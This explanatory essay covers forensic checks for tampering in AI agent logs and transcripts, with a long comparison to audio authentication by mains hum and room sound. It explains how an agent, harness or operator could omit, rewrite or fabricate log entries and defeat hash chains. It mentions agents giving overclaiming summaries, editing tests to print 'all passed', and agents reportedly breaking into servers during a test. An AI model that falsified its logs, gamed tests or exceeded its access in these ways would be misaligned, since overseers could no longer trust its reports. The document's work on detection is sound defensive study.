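# Environmental consistency checks as evidence of tampering with AI system logs and transcripts

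## What agent records are and how they can be falsified

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Software around the model records each run, and customers, auditors and developers usually have little other evidence of what the agent did. Environmental consistency checks test such a record for tampering. The examiner checks whether the incidental details of the agent's environment that ended up in the record are consistent with each other, rather than examining the record's main content.

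In an invented example, a coding agent's log shows that the agent started a project's test suite at 14:02:11. The next line, stamped 14:02:15, shows that all 212 tests passed and that the run took ten minutes and four seconds, but the timestamps are only four seconds apart. The software stamps every line it writes, so a person who invented the result would also have had to remember to change the timestamps on this line and every later one. These timestamps are ambient traces, which are by-products of the logging and weren't recorded to prove anything about the tests. A consistency check tests whether a record's ambient traces agree with each other and with outside sources, and a disagreement is called a mismatch. Forensic audio examiners use the hum that mains electricity leaves on a recording in the same way.

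A mismatch does not prove tampering. The test program may have replayed a stored result, including the old running time, because no code had changed since the last run. Or the computer may have set its clock back by ten minutes halfway through. How much the four seconds should count against the log depends on how often such innocent faults occur compared with how often a forger would make this mistake.

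### From a tool call to a line in the log

A model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It can express the intent to call a tool, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, but it cannot carry out the call. The harness (some authors say scaffold) is the software that runs the agent, executes the model's requests and usually writes the record. A tool call is one request by the model to run a command or use a service, together with the result.

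Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, describes the loop for its Claude models. Applied to the test suite, and supposing that three tests really failed, it runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the tool's name, the command to run and an identifier. These words are the model's own.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the command. The test program prints "3 failed" and returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The machine produces both.
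4. The harness copies the printed output into a result, labels it with the same identifier and sends it to the model, along with the whole conversation up to that point.
5. The model reads the result and makes its next request, or stops.
6. Somewhere along the way the harness adds the request, the result and the time to the record.

So the model never acts on the machine directly. Its only information about the tests comes from the harness, which also writes the only record available to a later reader. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness is the record's only writer in all of them. In one common exception to the path above, Anthropic's own servers run some tools, including web search, and the harness receives a report of a search that it did not perform.

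A transcript records an agent's full run in order: messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model wrote out. A tool log contains only the tool calls. An evaluation record covers a test of the agent and includes the task, the transcript and the score. Logs usually also contain timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), which *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) classes as metadata. Most readers skip the metadata, but it contains a good share of the ambient traces.

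None of these files is protected against editing. For example, Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes functions for reading and writing evaluation logs. Researchers routinely use such functions to correct and rescore logs, but they also mean that the file format offers no protection against tampering.

An agent's transcript is also distinct from the outcome in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with a statement that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

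Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

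### Who could falsify a record, and where

Dai and colleagues sort false records by how they were falsified. An omission leaves something out, such as a failed test run, so that only a later, successful run remains. A rewrite changes what was recorded, for example from "3 failed" to "all passed". A fabrication adds an event that never happened, such as an extra test run. Omissions can also arise without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a popular harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

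Four parties could be behind a deliberate falsification, and each can get at a different stretch of the path.

| Falsifier | What it can reach | What normally lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own requests, reasoning and closing summary; any file or program that its tools have permission to change | The harness and the record file, if these sit outside its permissions |
| The harness | Everything that passes between model and machine, and every line of the record | What the operating system, the model's provider or a remote service logs for itself |
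| The operator, who runs the harness | The harness, the machine, the stored record and any signing keys, at any time | Copies in the hands of the provider and other outside parties |
| An outsider | Whatever account or machine it breaks into, often just the stored record | The rest |

The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than a table makes them look. An agent with a command line may well have write access to the folder that holds its own log, in which case it can change anything already in the file, just as an editor could. An outsider who takes over the whole machine can do whatever the operator can from that moment on. An agent can also mislead without touching the log. If it alters the test program to print "all passed", the harness will accurately record that output. The harness will also accurately record a closing summary that claims more than the agent did, and agents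 have produced such summaries in real use.

For all four parties, it also matters whether the false result replaces the true one before or after the model sees it. Suppose again that three tests failed and the log reads "all passed".

If somebody made that change after the run, the model had already received the failures, and its next messages respond to them by opening the failing file, proposing a fix and rerunning the tests. A forger who edits only that one line leaves a transcript in which the agent tries to fix tests that are recorded as passing. The true result also survives in the model provider's stored traffic, if there is any, probably in many copies, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request.

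If the change came earlier, between the test program and the model, that evidence is gone. The model received "all passed" and acted on it, so its later messages are consistent with the false line, which also appears in the provider's copy. Only evidence from the machine that ran the tests can still reveal the change, such as the exit code, the time the process took or the files it left. Dai and colleagues built a harness that made this kind of change for an experiment, and an exit code logged outside the harness revealed it.

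The contradictions a false record leaves depend more on what the model saw than on when the edit was made. A harness that shows the model the true output and immediately writes a false one to the log leaves much the same contradictions as a person who edits the file a week later. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so even a late edit to it contradicts neither what the model wrote nor the provider's files.

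### What a seal shows

The standard way to protect a log is to seal it with a hash chain or signature, which shows that the record has not changed since it was sealed. Both use a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string called its digest. The same text always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and a well-designed function makes it impractical to find a second text with the same digest as the first.

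In a hash chain each digest covers one entry and the digest before it. With r_i for the i-th entry and h_i for its digest,

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i-1)),

starting from some fixed value h_0. Here are three entries, with invented digests cut down to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Digest in the log | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the test suite | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | "3 failed", edited to "all passed" | a40b | e853 |
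| 3 | open the failing file | 19d2 | 5f77 |

An examiner who recomputes the second digest from the edited text gets e853, but the log has a40b, which reveals the edit. The forger can replace a40b with e853, but then the third digest no longer matches. It was computed partly from a40b, and recomputing it with e853 gives 5f77, while the log still has 19d2.

But the forger can overwrite 19d2 as well. All three digests then match their entries, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. Computing H takes no secret, so anyone who controls the whole file can quickly rebuild the chain from any point onwards. In *BioFirewall*, a system that screens AI-written plans for genome editing, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) concede that their own log's chain catches accidental corruption and tampering by people without special access, but misses a rewrite by whoever administers both the log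 and the checker. They add that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the chain can't show whether entries have been cut from the end.

With a digital signature, only the holder of a private key can sign the last digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This prevents people without the private key from signing a rebuilt chain. It offers little protection against a harness or operator that holds the key, since either can rebuild the chain and sign it again.

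The writer can still change the log undetected unless someone else holds the last digest. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking digests to date documents in 1991, and timestamping services now follow a common internet standard. The writer sends the service the digest 19d2, and the service returns a signed statement that 19d2 existed at, say, 14:10, without seeing the log's contents. If the operator rebuilds the chain a week later, it ends in 5f77, which the 14:10 statement does not cover, and a new statement would bear the later date. Deleting the third entry is also detectable, because the log then ends in a40b. The timestamp therefore exposes changes made to these entries after 14:10, but not earlier changes or anything that was already false when the harness wrote it.

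Several systems from 2026 combine these parts for agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one in which each entry carries the digest of the previous entry. Every hundred entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree by hashing the digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value represents the whole batch. It combines this value with the one for the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain.

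The paper tested the scheme on a synthetic log of 10,000 entries, altered at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions. It missed those at the final entry, which has no later entry to carry its digest, but the published batch values exposed them. The chain did not expose any of the ten forked histories, in which a writer keeps two versions with a common beginning and can show them to different people. Because each version is internally consistent, only the published value could distinguish them, and it did in all ten cases. Publishing the values for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper blockchains, by the paper's estimate. At one entry per second, batches of a hundred leave a 100-second window in which the writer can still revise entries. A timestamping service or a public append-only log would provide much of the same protection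 if the parties to a dispute had agreed beforehand to trust its operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for a complete log. An action that bypasses the recorder is never logged, and hashing cannot recover it. They also do not vouch for entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine, a limit they take from Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 work on secure audit logs.

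*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) lists everything a user has to trust before relying on its system's signatures, timestamps and append-only log. The list includes the software that captures events and the person who keeps the signing key. A keyholder can sign a false account of a run, and no later check will detect it. The system's guarantee also does not cover runs that never reached the log. The design can itself cause omissions, because recording must never hold up the agent, so the system drops or summarises events when the local buffer fills. In the paper's evaluation, the system captured every model call it should have, but only about 65 per cent, on average, of the evidence streams that ten test scenarios declared, mainly because it does not yet cover some kinds of event.

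### Integrity, truth and completeness

These limits come from three properties that are easily confused. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was sealed. It is true if the events in it happened, and complete if it includes every event that happened. A seal is evidence only of integrity. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write falsehoods into its log as it ran, the harness's own hash chain verified every time. The log with the ten-minute test suite could likewise have a valid hash chain, a valid signature and a prompt timestamp, if the harness wrote the false line at 14:02:15 and sealed it immediately. A consistency check can add evidence about whether the record is true, such as the four-second gap in that log.

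Completeness is harder to check because a missing entry leaves no text to examine. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a firm's agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, passes verification, and lists three external emails with attachments. The log of the firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues withhold a verdict on that email until another record shows who sent it. The gateway's log is a second record, meaning an account of the same run by a party that the writer of the first record does not control. Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (whether the recorded events happened)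 from completeness, and they test completeness by taking items from outside sources and looking for each one in the books.

Zhao and colleagues also give a short proof that reading the agent's log more carefully could not have settled the matter. The proof compares two versions of the month. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In the other, it sent the same two emails and a third without permission, which it left out of its log. The log and its seals are identical in both versions, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, and a verdict of "every email had permission" would be wrong in the second. However, a single authenticated email is enough to refute that claim if a complete list of permissions does not cover it, however much else is missing.

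## How examiners authenticate audio from mains hum and room sound

An omission can be easier to detect in an audio recording than in a log, because a cut may leave a mark on the sound that remains. Mains electricity puts a faint hum into many recordings, and the hum continues through both speech and silence. If somebody removes ten seconds of talk, ten seconds of hum go too, and the hum before the cut usually doesn't line up with the hum after it. The pitch of the hum also varies slightly from minute to minute. Police laboratories and others record these variations, so an examiner can often use their records to work out the date and time of a recording.

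Catalin Grigoras, a Romanian audio specialist, developed the mains hum method in the early 2000s. Examiners can also compare the sound of the room in different parts of a recording, which helps when the hum is too weak to use.

### Why the hum wanders

Mains current alternates 50 times a second in Europe and much of Asia, and 60 times a second in North America. The exact rate, the electric network frequency (ENF), depends on the balance between supply and demand. When customers draw more power than the power stations feed in, the generators slow down a little and the frequency drops; a surplus speeds them up. Crime+Investigation's *The hidden electrical noise that can catch criminals* gives the example of a surge in demand when a popular television programme ends and millions of people switch on their kettles. The grid's controllers keep correcting such imbalances, so the frequency fluctuates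 around its nominal value. *ANCHOR-Grid*, a 2025 paper on authenticating computer models of power grids, puts the range at 0.02 Hz either side of 60 Hz in the United States, and from 0.05 Hz below to 0.03 Hz above the nominal value in Europe and Asia.

All the generators on a grid turn in step, so at any moment the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on it. *ANCHOR-Grid* shows matching curves from two American cities 180 miles apart. Zjalic, in *The Future Of ENF Systems*, reports a correlation of 0.99 (1 is a perfect match) between curves from two British loggers more than 100 miles apart. Britain has a single grid, while the United States has separate ones for the east, the west and Texas. The frequency of each grid drifts differently, so the hum can also help narrow down where somebody made a recording. The University of York (2022) gives the example of an alibi recording supposedly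 made abroad that turns out to match the British log.

Wires, sockets and appliances create electromagnetic fields at the mains frequency, and a recorder's circuits pick these up as hum. A recorder plugged into the wall usually picks up more hum than a battery-powered one. Recording equipment also distorts the hum slightly, which adds weaker copies, called harmonics, at whole-number multiples of its frequency, such as 100 and 150 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. When the mains frequency drifts, the harmonics drift in proportion.

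### Reading the frequency from a recording

The examiner first filters out everything except a narrow band around the mains frequency, or around a harmonic if that is clearer. The examiner then divides the recording into short overlapping windows and finds the frequency where each window's spectrum peaks. This gives a curve with one reading per window.

The length of the window matters a great deal. A window of T seconds can only separate frequencies that are about 1/T Hz apart. One second gives steps of 1 Hz, which is far too coarse for a drift of a few hundredths. Chuang, Garg and Wu (2012), in *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?*, used windows of 16 seconds, which give steps of about 0.06 Hz. Even these are wider than most of the drift, so examiners estimate where the true peak lies between two steps. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic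 Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, do this by fitting a parabola through the highest point of the spectrum and its two neighbours:

δ = ½ (α − γ) / (α − 2β + γ)

f = (f_k + δ Δf) / h

Here β is the height of the highest point, α and γ are the heights of the points just below and above it in frequency, f_k is the frequency of the highest point and Δf is the frequency step between points. The harmonic number h is 1 for the hum itself, 2 for its second harmonic and so on. Suppose the highest point is at 50 Hz with a height of 10, and the points just below and above it have heights of 4 and 6. Then δ is 0.1, and with steps of 0.0625 Hz the estimate is 50.006 Hz.

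Noise limits how far this refinement can go. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, use a standard lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate from a window of N samples:

variance ≥ 12 / (SNR · N(N² − 1)) × (f_s / 2π)²

SNR is the hum's power divided by the noise's power, and f_s is the number of samples per second. If the hum has a hundredth of the noise's power and is sampled 400 times a second, the typical error for a one-second window is at least 0.28 Hz, which is too large to show the drift. For a 16-second window, the error can be as low as 0.004 Hz, which is small enough.

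Longer windows average out any changes inside them, which makes an edit harder to locate. This hardly matters for dating a recording, since the grid's frequency changes slowly.

### Matching the curve to a reference

The reference is a log of the frequency at a wall socket somewhere on the same grid. To date a recording, the examiner slides its curve x along the reference r and measures the fit at every offset k. One measure is the squared error, which should be as small as possible:

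E(k) = Σ_n (x[n] − r[n+k])²

The other is the correlation, which should be as close to 1 as possible:

ρ(k) = Σ_n (x[n] − x̄)(r[n+k] − r̄_k) / √( Σ_n (x[n] − x̄)² · Σ_n (r[n+k] − r̄_k)² )

where x̄ is the average of the recording's curve and r̄_k the average of the stretch of reference beside it.

This invented example is much shorter than any real one. In thousandths of a hertz above 50 Hz, the reference readings are 3, 5, 9, 8, 4, 2, 6, and the recording's readings are 7, 11, 10, 6.

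| Offset | Stretch of reference | Squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 5, 9, 8 | 57 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 5, 9, 8, 4 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9, 8, 4, 2 | 65 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 8, 4, 2, 6 | 114 | −0.76 |

Both measures give offset 1 as the best match, but the squared error there is 16 rather than zero because every reading from the recording is 2 too high. A recorder whose clock runs 40 parts per million slow would produce this shift. The shift doesn't affect the correlation, because the formula subtracts the averages. In *Application of power system frequency for digital audio authentication* (2012), Liu, Yuan and colleagues estimate the recorder's clock error and correct for it while they search.

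Examiners can use a reference to detect edits as well as to date a recording. If somebody has cut five minutes out of an interview, the part after the cut matches the reference five minutes later than it would if the recording were continuous. If a forger has joined recordings from two different days, each part matches the reference for the day it was recorded.

Examiners had long assumed, without much evidence, that a recording must be about ten minutes long to be matched reliably. Hua and colleagues tested this on about three years of their own readings from the Central China grid. They took clips from the readings, added noise, and counted a match as correct if it fell within ten seconds of the true time. With noise about 300 times as powerful as the hum, one-minute clips matched correctly only half the time, even when the search covered only one hour of readings. Five-minute clips reached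 about 90 per cent. Clips of eight minutes or more always matched correctly, even in searches covering a thousand times their length. When the noise was a thousand times as powerful as the hum, no clip length worked.

Short clips can't be dated reliably because the mains frequency changes slowly. One minute of the frequency curve is often little more than a gentle slope, and similar slopes occur many times in a week. When Hua and colleagues replaced the grid's readings with independent random numbers, even one-minute clips had almost no false matches.

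Similar stretches in the reference recording also make a high correlation weaker evidence than it seems. For a noise-free ten-minute clip, a week of reference contained about 1,000 stretches that correlated at 0.8 or more, including about 200 at 0.9 or more. Many of these were probably the true moment shifted by a few seconds, but the rest could mislead an examiner who looked only at the score. When Chuang and colleagues compared a ten-minute audio recording with the mains signal from the same ten minutes, the correlation was 0.86. A score like that supports a date somebody has already claimed, but to establish an unknown date, it must also be clearly higher than the score of every other candidate.

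The clips in the Chinese study came from the reference, so they had none of the faults of a real recorder. Wyton and Rehman used real recordings from a public collection that Hua compiled. The usual spectral method got a usable curve from only 10 per cent of them, and a different way of estimating the frequency raised this to 38 per cent. For the recordings with usable curves, the match at the claimed time separated true times from false ones perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Over all 40 recordings, the AUC was 0.774. The perfect score therefore probably comes from about fifteen recordings, and the method was of little use on the others.

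### Finding a cut without a reference

The hum is close to a regular wave, and its phase is the point it has reached in its cycle, expressed as an angle. In d seconds, a wave of frequency f advances by 2πfd radians. If somebody cuts out d seconds, the wave after the cut is further along than it should be by

Δφ = 2πfd (mod 2π)

where "mod 2π" means that whole cycles drop out. At 50 Hz a cycle lasts 0.02 seconds. A cut of 0.105 seconds removes 5.25 cycles, and the extra quarter of a cycle leaves a jump of 90 degrees. A cut of 0.100 seconds removes exactly five cycles and leaves no jump at all. If the length of a cut is random, the jump is equally likely to be any angle, so about one cut in nine leaves a jump of less than 20 degrees in either direction, which noise may hide.

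Drift in the grid frequency makes longer cuts easier to detect. At exactly 50 Hz, a 60-second cut removes 3,000 whole cycles and should leave no jump in the hum's phase. If the grid averaged 50.01 Hz during that minute, the cut removes 3,000.6 cycles and the phase jumps by 216 degrees. The same drift shifts the phase by only about a third of a degree over the 0.100-second cut.

In 2013 Nicolalde-Rodríguez, Apolinário and Biscainho, in *Audio Authenticity Based on the Discontinuity of ENF Higher Harmonics*, described an automatic version of this test. The program filters the recording tightly around the hum and divides it into blocks ten cycles long, each starting one cycle after the last. It estimates the phase φ(b) of each block b and takes the difference from the block before, φ′(b) = φ(b) − φ(b−1). If the hum is unbroken, these differences stay almost constant, even when the frequency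 is slightly off its nominal value. A cut produces a burst of unusual ones. The program measures their spread over all B blocks, with m as their average, and flags the recording if the result exceeds a threshold:

F = 100 log [ (1/(B−1)) Σ (φ′(b) − m)² ]

For the test recordings, the researchers took 100 clips of 30 to 60 seconds from two hour-long telephone calls in Rio de Janeiro and made an edited version of each, half with something deleted and half with something inserted. They placed the edits in silences, where even an attentive listener would not notice them. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test missed 7 per cent of the edited clips and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the unedited ones. Both rates rose to 24 per cent when the test used the third harmonic, which an examiner might need if somebody had filtered out the hum itself.

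A flag based on the hum itself is about thirteen times as likely for an edited clip as for an unedited one. A flag based on the third harmonic is about three times as likely, which is weak evidence on its own. Both ratios are probably somewhat too high, because Nicolalde-Rodríguez and colleagues set the threshold on the same clips they used to measure the errors. They recommend that an examiner always look at the phase plot as well.

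Later work has mostly replaced the hand-made threshold with machine learning. *Detection of Audio Tampering Based on Electric Network Frequency Signal* (2023) reports accuracies of 91 to 93 per cent on a new Chinese database. In *1D-CNN-based audio tampering detection using ENF signals*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the Rio recordings that told edited clips from unedited ones with 96.5 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 93.75 per cent when it also had to name the type of edit. A deletion breaks the hum in one place, an insertion in two, and a swap of two passages in four.

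There are two reasons to be careful with the 2024 result. The researchers took ten ten-second clips from each original recording, and since the recordings reportedly lasted 30 to 40 seconds, the clips must overlap. Unless all the clips from each recording went into either the training set or the test set, the network was trained on parts of its test material. The paper also gives the mains frequency of these recordings as 50 Hz and uses bands at 50, 100 and 150 Hz, but Rio's mains runs at 60 Hz, as the makers of the collection say. If the paper's description is accurate, the bands mostly missed the hum, and the network must have detected the edits from something else.

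### The London firearms case

Prosecutors used hum evidence in the case against Hume Bent and two other men for supplying guns to gangs in south London. Undercover police had recorded an arms deal, and the defence claimed that the police had strung together separate recordings. Alan Cooper, an examiner at the Metropolitan Police, testified about the hum. The force's laboratory had been logging the mains frequency since 2005. According to *Hum from mains electricity helps UK crimefighters*, GMA Network's summary of a BBC report, Cooper's team used several forms of analysis and found good-quality hum that matched the dates and times the police had given. In October 2012 Croydon Crown Court sentenced the three men to a total of 33 years.

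Press accounts probably give the hum too much credit for the convictions. Heart's *Three Jailed For Supplying Guns* (2012) reported that police had recovered six firearms and found equipment for making ammunition at one defendant's home, and that two of the men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to supply ammunition. The hum helped to establish whether the recordings were continuous and came from the times the police had given, but it had no bearing on who was speaking or what they meant.

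The police had also supplied both the recordings and the log that confirmed them. A defence expert would probably not have had to rely on that log, because JP French Associates, a private laboratory, had kept its own for several years. Comparing the two would have exposed a false entry in either. UPI (2012) quotes Cooper as saying that examiners can "exactly date and time" a recording from its hum. According to the Chinese figures, this is true of long recordings with a clear hum but not of a noisy clip lasting a minute or two.

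### Room sound

A microphone picks up a voice directly and then, slightly later, as reflections from the walls, floor and furniture. A tiled bathroom and a carpeted office change the same voice in different ways, and each has its own background noise. If the room sound changes abruptly during a conversation that supposedly took place in one room, somebody may have joined two recordings.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Using Environmental Signature*, describe a recording as

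y(t) = h(t) ∗ s(t) + η(t)

where s is the clean voice, η is the background noise and h is the room's response, which stands for all the reflections together. The symbol ∗ means that the room adds delayed and weakened copies of the voice to itself. In the spectrum this becomes a simple multiplication, so subtracting the logarithm of the clean voice's spectrum from that of the recording leaves the room's contribution plus a term for the noise. The examiner doesn't have the clean voice. The method estimates it from a statistical model of clean speech by many speakers, and averages the difference over a window of a few seconds. The result is a signature of the room, which shows how much the room and its noise raise or lower each frequency.

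The program then correlates each window's signature with those from the start of the recording, and marks the window as suspect if the correlation is below a threshold. Since forgers usually insert whole passages, it keeps the mark only if most neighbouring windows are also suspect. In one pair of simulated rooms, two signatures from the same room correlated at 0.81, and signatures from different rooms correlated at 0.001.

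For a more realistic test, the researchers used 60 recordings of three people reading five texts in four places: outdoors, a small office, a stairwell and a restroom. They joined recordings from different places and compressed them as MP3 files. At 32 kilobits per second or more, the program classified 92 to 94 per cent of three-second windows correctly, but only 83 to 85 per cent of one-second windows. Strong background noise could require windows of more than five seconds, which make it harder to locate the join precisely. In the related experiments on uncompressed audio, the two halves also came from different speakers. The program may have been partly detecting the change of voice, since its estimate of the clean speech is only approximate.

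Examiners can also try to identify the room where a recording was made. In *Roomprints for forensic audio applications*, Moore, Brookes and Naylor (2013) measured reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to die away, at different frequencies. They identified the correct room from these measurements in 96 per cent of trials.

Examiners can't use room sound to detect a sentence deleted from a conversation in a single room, because the acoustics are the same on both sides of the cut. The phase of the mains hum may still jump there. A battery-powered recorder may pick up too little hum for a phase test but still capture the room's echo clearly.

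### When the hum is missing or misleading

Many genuine recordings contain no usable hum. Good microphones and professional equipment suppress it, and outdoors there may be no mains wiring nearby. Battery-powered recorders can still pick it up. El Gemayel (2013), in *Feasibility of using Electrical Network Frequency fluctuations*, found a 60 Hz component in one, but a strong component in recorders on mains power. Sharing a file online weakens the hum further, because platforms recompress the audio. Wyton and Rehman therefore treat a missing hum as uninformative.

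Telephone calls are particularly difficult because the traditional standard for telephone speech carries only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, which removes the hum and its lowest harmonics. *Detection of Electric Network Frequency in Audio Using Multi-HCNet* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a call between Beijing and Wuhan in which the 50 Hz hum was no longer visible but its higher harmonics had survived. The paper's neural network uses harmonics up to the 116th. It was up to 98.84 per cent accurate at detecting whether a recording contained hum, and averaged just over 80 per cent on audio without the low frequencies. Detecting hum only shows the examiner that there is something to analyse, and extracting a curve accurate enough to date the call is harder.

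Reference logs of mains frequency are also patchy. Wyton and Rehman note that public logs exist for Britain and continental Europe, while access to American data is restricted and China publishes none. Anyone can start a log with a small computer and a wall socket, but it won't cover recordings made before it started.

Video has a version of the hum because mains lighting flickers at twice the mains frequency, but the camera can produce flicker at the same frequency. A camera that takes 25 frames a second also produces small changes in brightness at multiples of 25 Hz, including 100 Hz, the frequency at which lights flicker on a 50 Hz grid. At 24 or 30 frames a second, one of the multiples is 120 Hz, which looks like a 60 Hz grid. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) reports that the apparent grid followed the frame rate in all 346 clips with common frame rates. The strength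 of the flicker didn't distinguish genuine video from AI-generated video either, with an AUC of 0.509 over 804 clips, which is practically chance. A plausible-looking flicker is therefore weak evidence that a video is genuine until an examiner has compared it with a log of the grid.

### A forger who knows the method

The accuracy figures above come from recordings whose hum nobody had tried to disguise. Chuang and colleagues studied what a forger familiar with the forensic literature could do. The hum occupies a very narrow band at known frequencies, so a forger can change it while hardly affecting the speech. In their experiment, removing the hum from a ten-minute recording lowered its correlation with the mains signal from 0.86 to −0.10, and listeners noticed no loss of quality. Removal left a conspicuous gap in the spectrum, but noise could fill it. The researchers also inserted false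 hum, using either an invented curve or a real one from another time. The usual extraction method then recovered the false curve with a little added noise. An examiner who relied on that curve alone would have dated the recording to the time the forger chose.

Their countermeasures all rest on one difference between real and planted hum. Let i stand for the sound inside the narrow band and o for everything outside it. The examiner wants to know how much more probable i is if the recording is forged than if it is genuine:

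P(i | forged) / P(i | genuine, o)

In a genuine recording, the same room, microphone and circuits produced both the hum and the rest of the sound, so the two are related. Planted hum comes from somewhere else and lacks that connection.

The simplest check compares harmonics. In a genuine recording, the curves at 60 and 180 Hz correlated at 0.66, while curves from two unrelated recordings averaged 0.02. This catches a forger who changes only the 60 Hz band. A more thorough forger changes the harmonics too, with little loss of sound quality, since examiners can reliably read only the lower ones. The check also gives no result when the harmonics of a genuine recording are too faint to read.

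Examiners can also compare changes in loudness. Sound inside the false band may grow and fade at different times from the sound just outside it, which leaves visible edges in a plot of the spectrum over time. The forger can respond by making the planted hum follow the loudness of the original band. This removed the edges but damaged the planted curve, whose correlation with the intended curve fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6 in 13 test files, well below the 0.86 of the genuine recording.

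An examiner who has an untouched recording from the same equipment can run further tests. Chuang and colleagues compared two statistics of the hum band, its variance and how sharply peaked its values were, and both distinguished forged from genuine audio. Matching the loudness made these statistics similar to those of the genuine audio again, but it also made the peak at 60 Hz higher than in the authentic files, which an examiner could also test for. The evidence for each step comes from a handful of recordings, which is enough to show that the step can work but too few to estimate how often.

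The paper then treats the contest as a game. The examiner runs several detectors and rejects a recording if any of them raises an alarm. The forger tries to keep the chance of an alarm low without spoiling the planted hum. Adding detectors also increases the chance of rejecting a genuine recording. If N independent detectors each raise a false alarm with probability p, the total false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep that rate at 5 per cent with five detectors, the examiner must set each one to raise a false alarm only about 1 per cent of the time, a setting that makes it miss more forgeries. Chuang and colleagues left solving the game to later work, so their paper doesn't establish which side has the advantage.

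A match on a single frequency band is therefore poor evidence against a capable forger. The examiner did better by testing whether the hum agreed with its harmonics, the surrounding sound and the recorder's usual behaviour, because a change that passed one test tended to fail another. Some papers still overlook these attacks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), for example, calls such signals "virtually impossible to forge". Wyton and Rehman are more careful, and state that their system offers no defence against a forger who splices in genuine hum from the right grid and time. Where the grid's log is public, a forger can look up the correct curve just as the examiner can.

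## What makes a trace hard to fake and a mismatch informative

How hard a trace is to fake depends on both the trace and what the forger knows and can access. For example, a forger who has the power grid's log still can't look up tomorrow's mains hum. Mains hum is good evidence because it usually meets four conditions: the forger can't predict it, the forger can't change the reference, it runs through the whole recording, and untampered recordings rarely depart from the expected pattern. Most candidate traces in an agent's log fail at least one of these conditions.

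### Four conditions

Examiners can date a recording from its hum only because the grid's frequency drifts unpredictably. If the grid ran at exactly 50 Hz, hum from any day would fit any other day. Many entries in an agent's log are predictable. A successful command nearly always returns exit code 0, and line 418 always follows line 417, so a forger can supply either without having seen a real run. Unpredictability also protects only against forgers who lack the true value. A harness that falsifies a result during the run can still read the correct time from the clock.

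The examiner also needs to compare the trace with something the forger cannot change. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024), a mathematical study of how components of a computer system report on one another, assumes that a component can tamper only with evidence it receives. If a component elsewhere signs the evidence before passing it on, the signature protects it from later tampering.

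An untouched copy of a record can help reveal tampering. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) describes how examiners in the World Anti-Doping Agency's dispute with its Russian counterpart recovered older versions of databases and compared them to find rows that somebody had added, deleted or altered. The current database alone would have revealed much less.

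METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used a less secure reference. METR, which evaluates AI models, was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test. It traced messages from the agents' shared message board back to their transcripts. Agents had gained administrator rights on the machines hosting the board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

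Vanini and colleagues score a source's resistance to tampering on seven factors, including whether the user can see the source, has permission to change it and has software that could edit it. They intend the scores for ordinary investigations rather than cases with highly advanced attackers. An agent with a command line can often see, change and edit nearly everything on its machine, so it may be able to tamper with a source that would resist an office worker.

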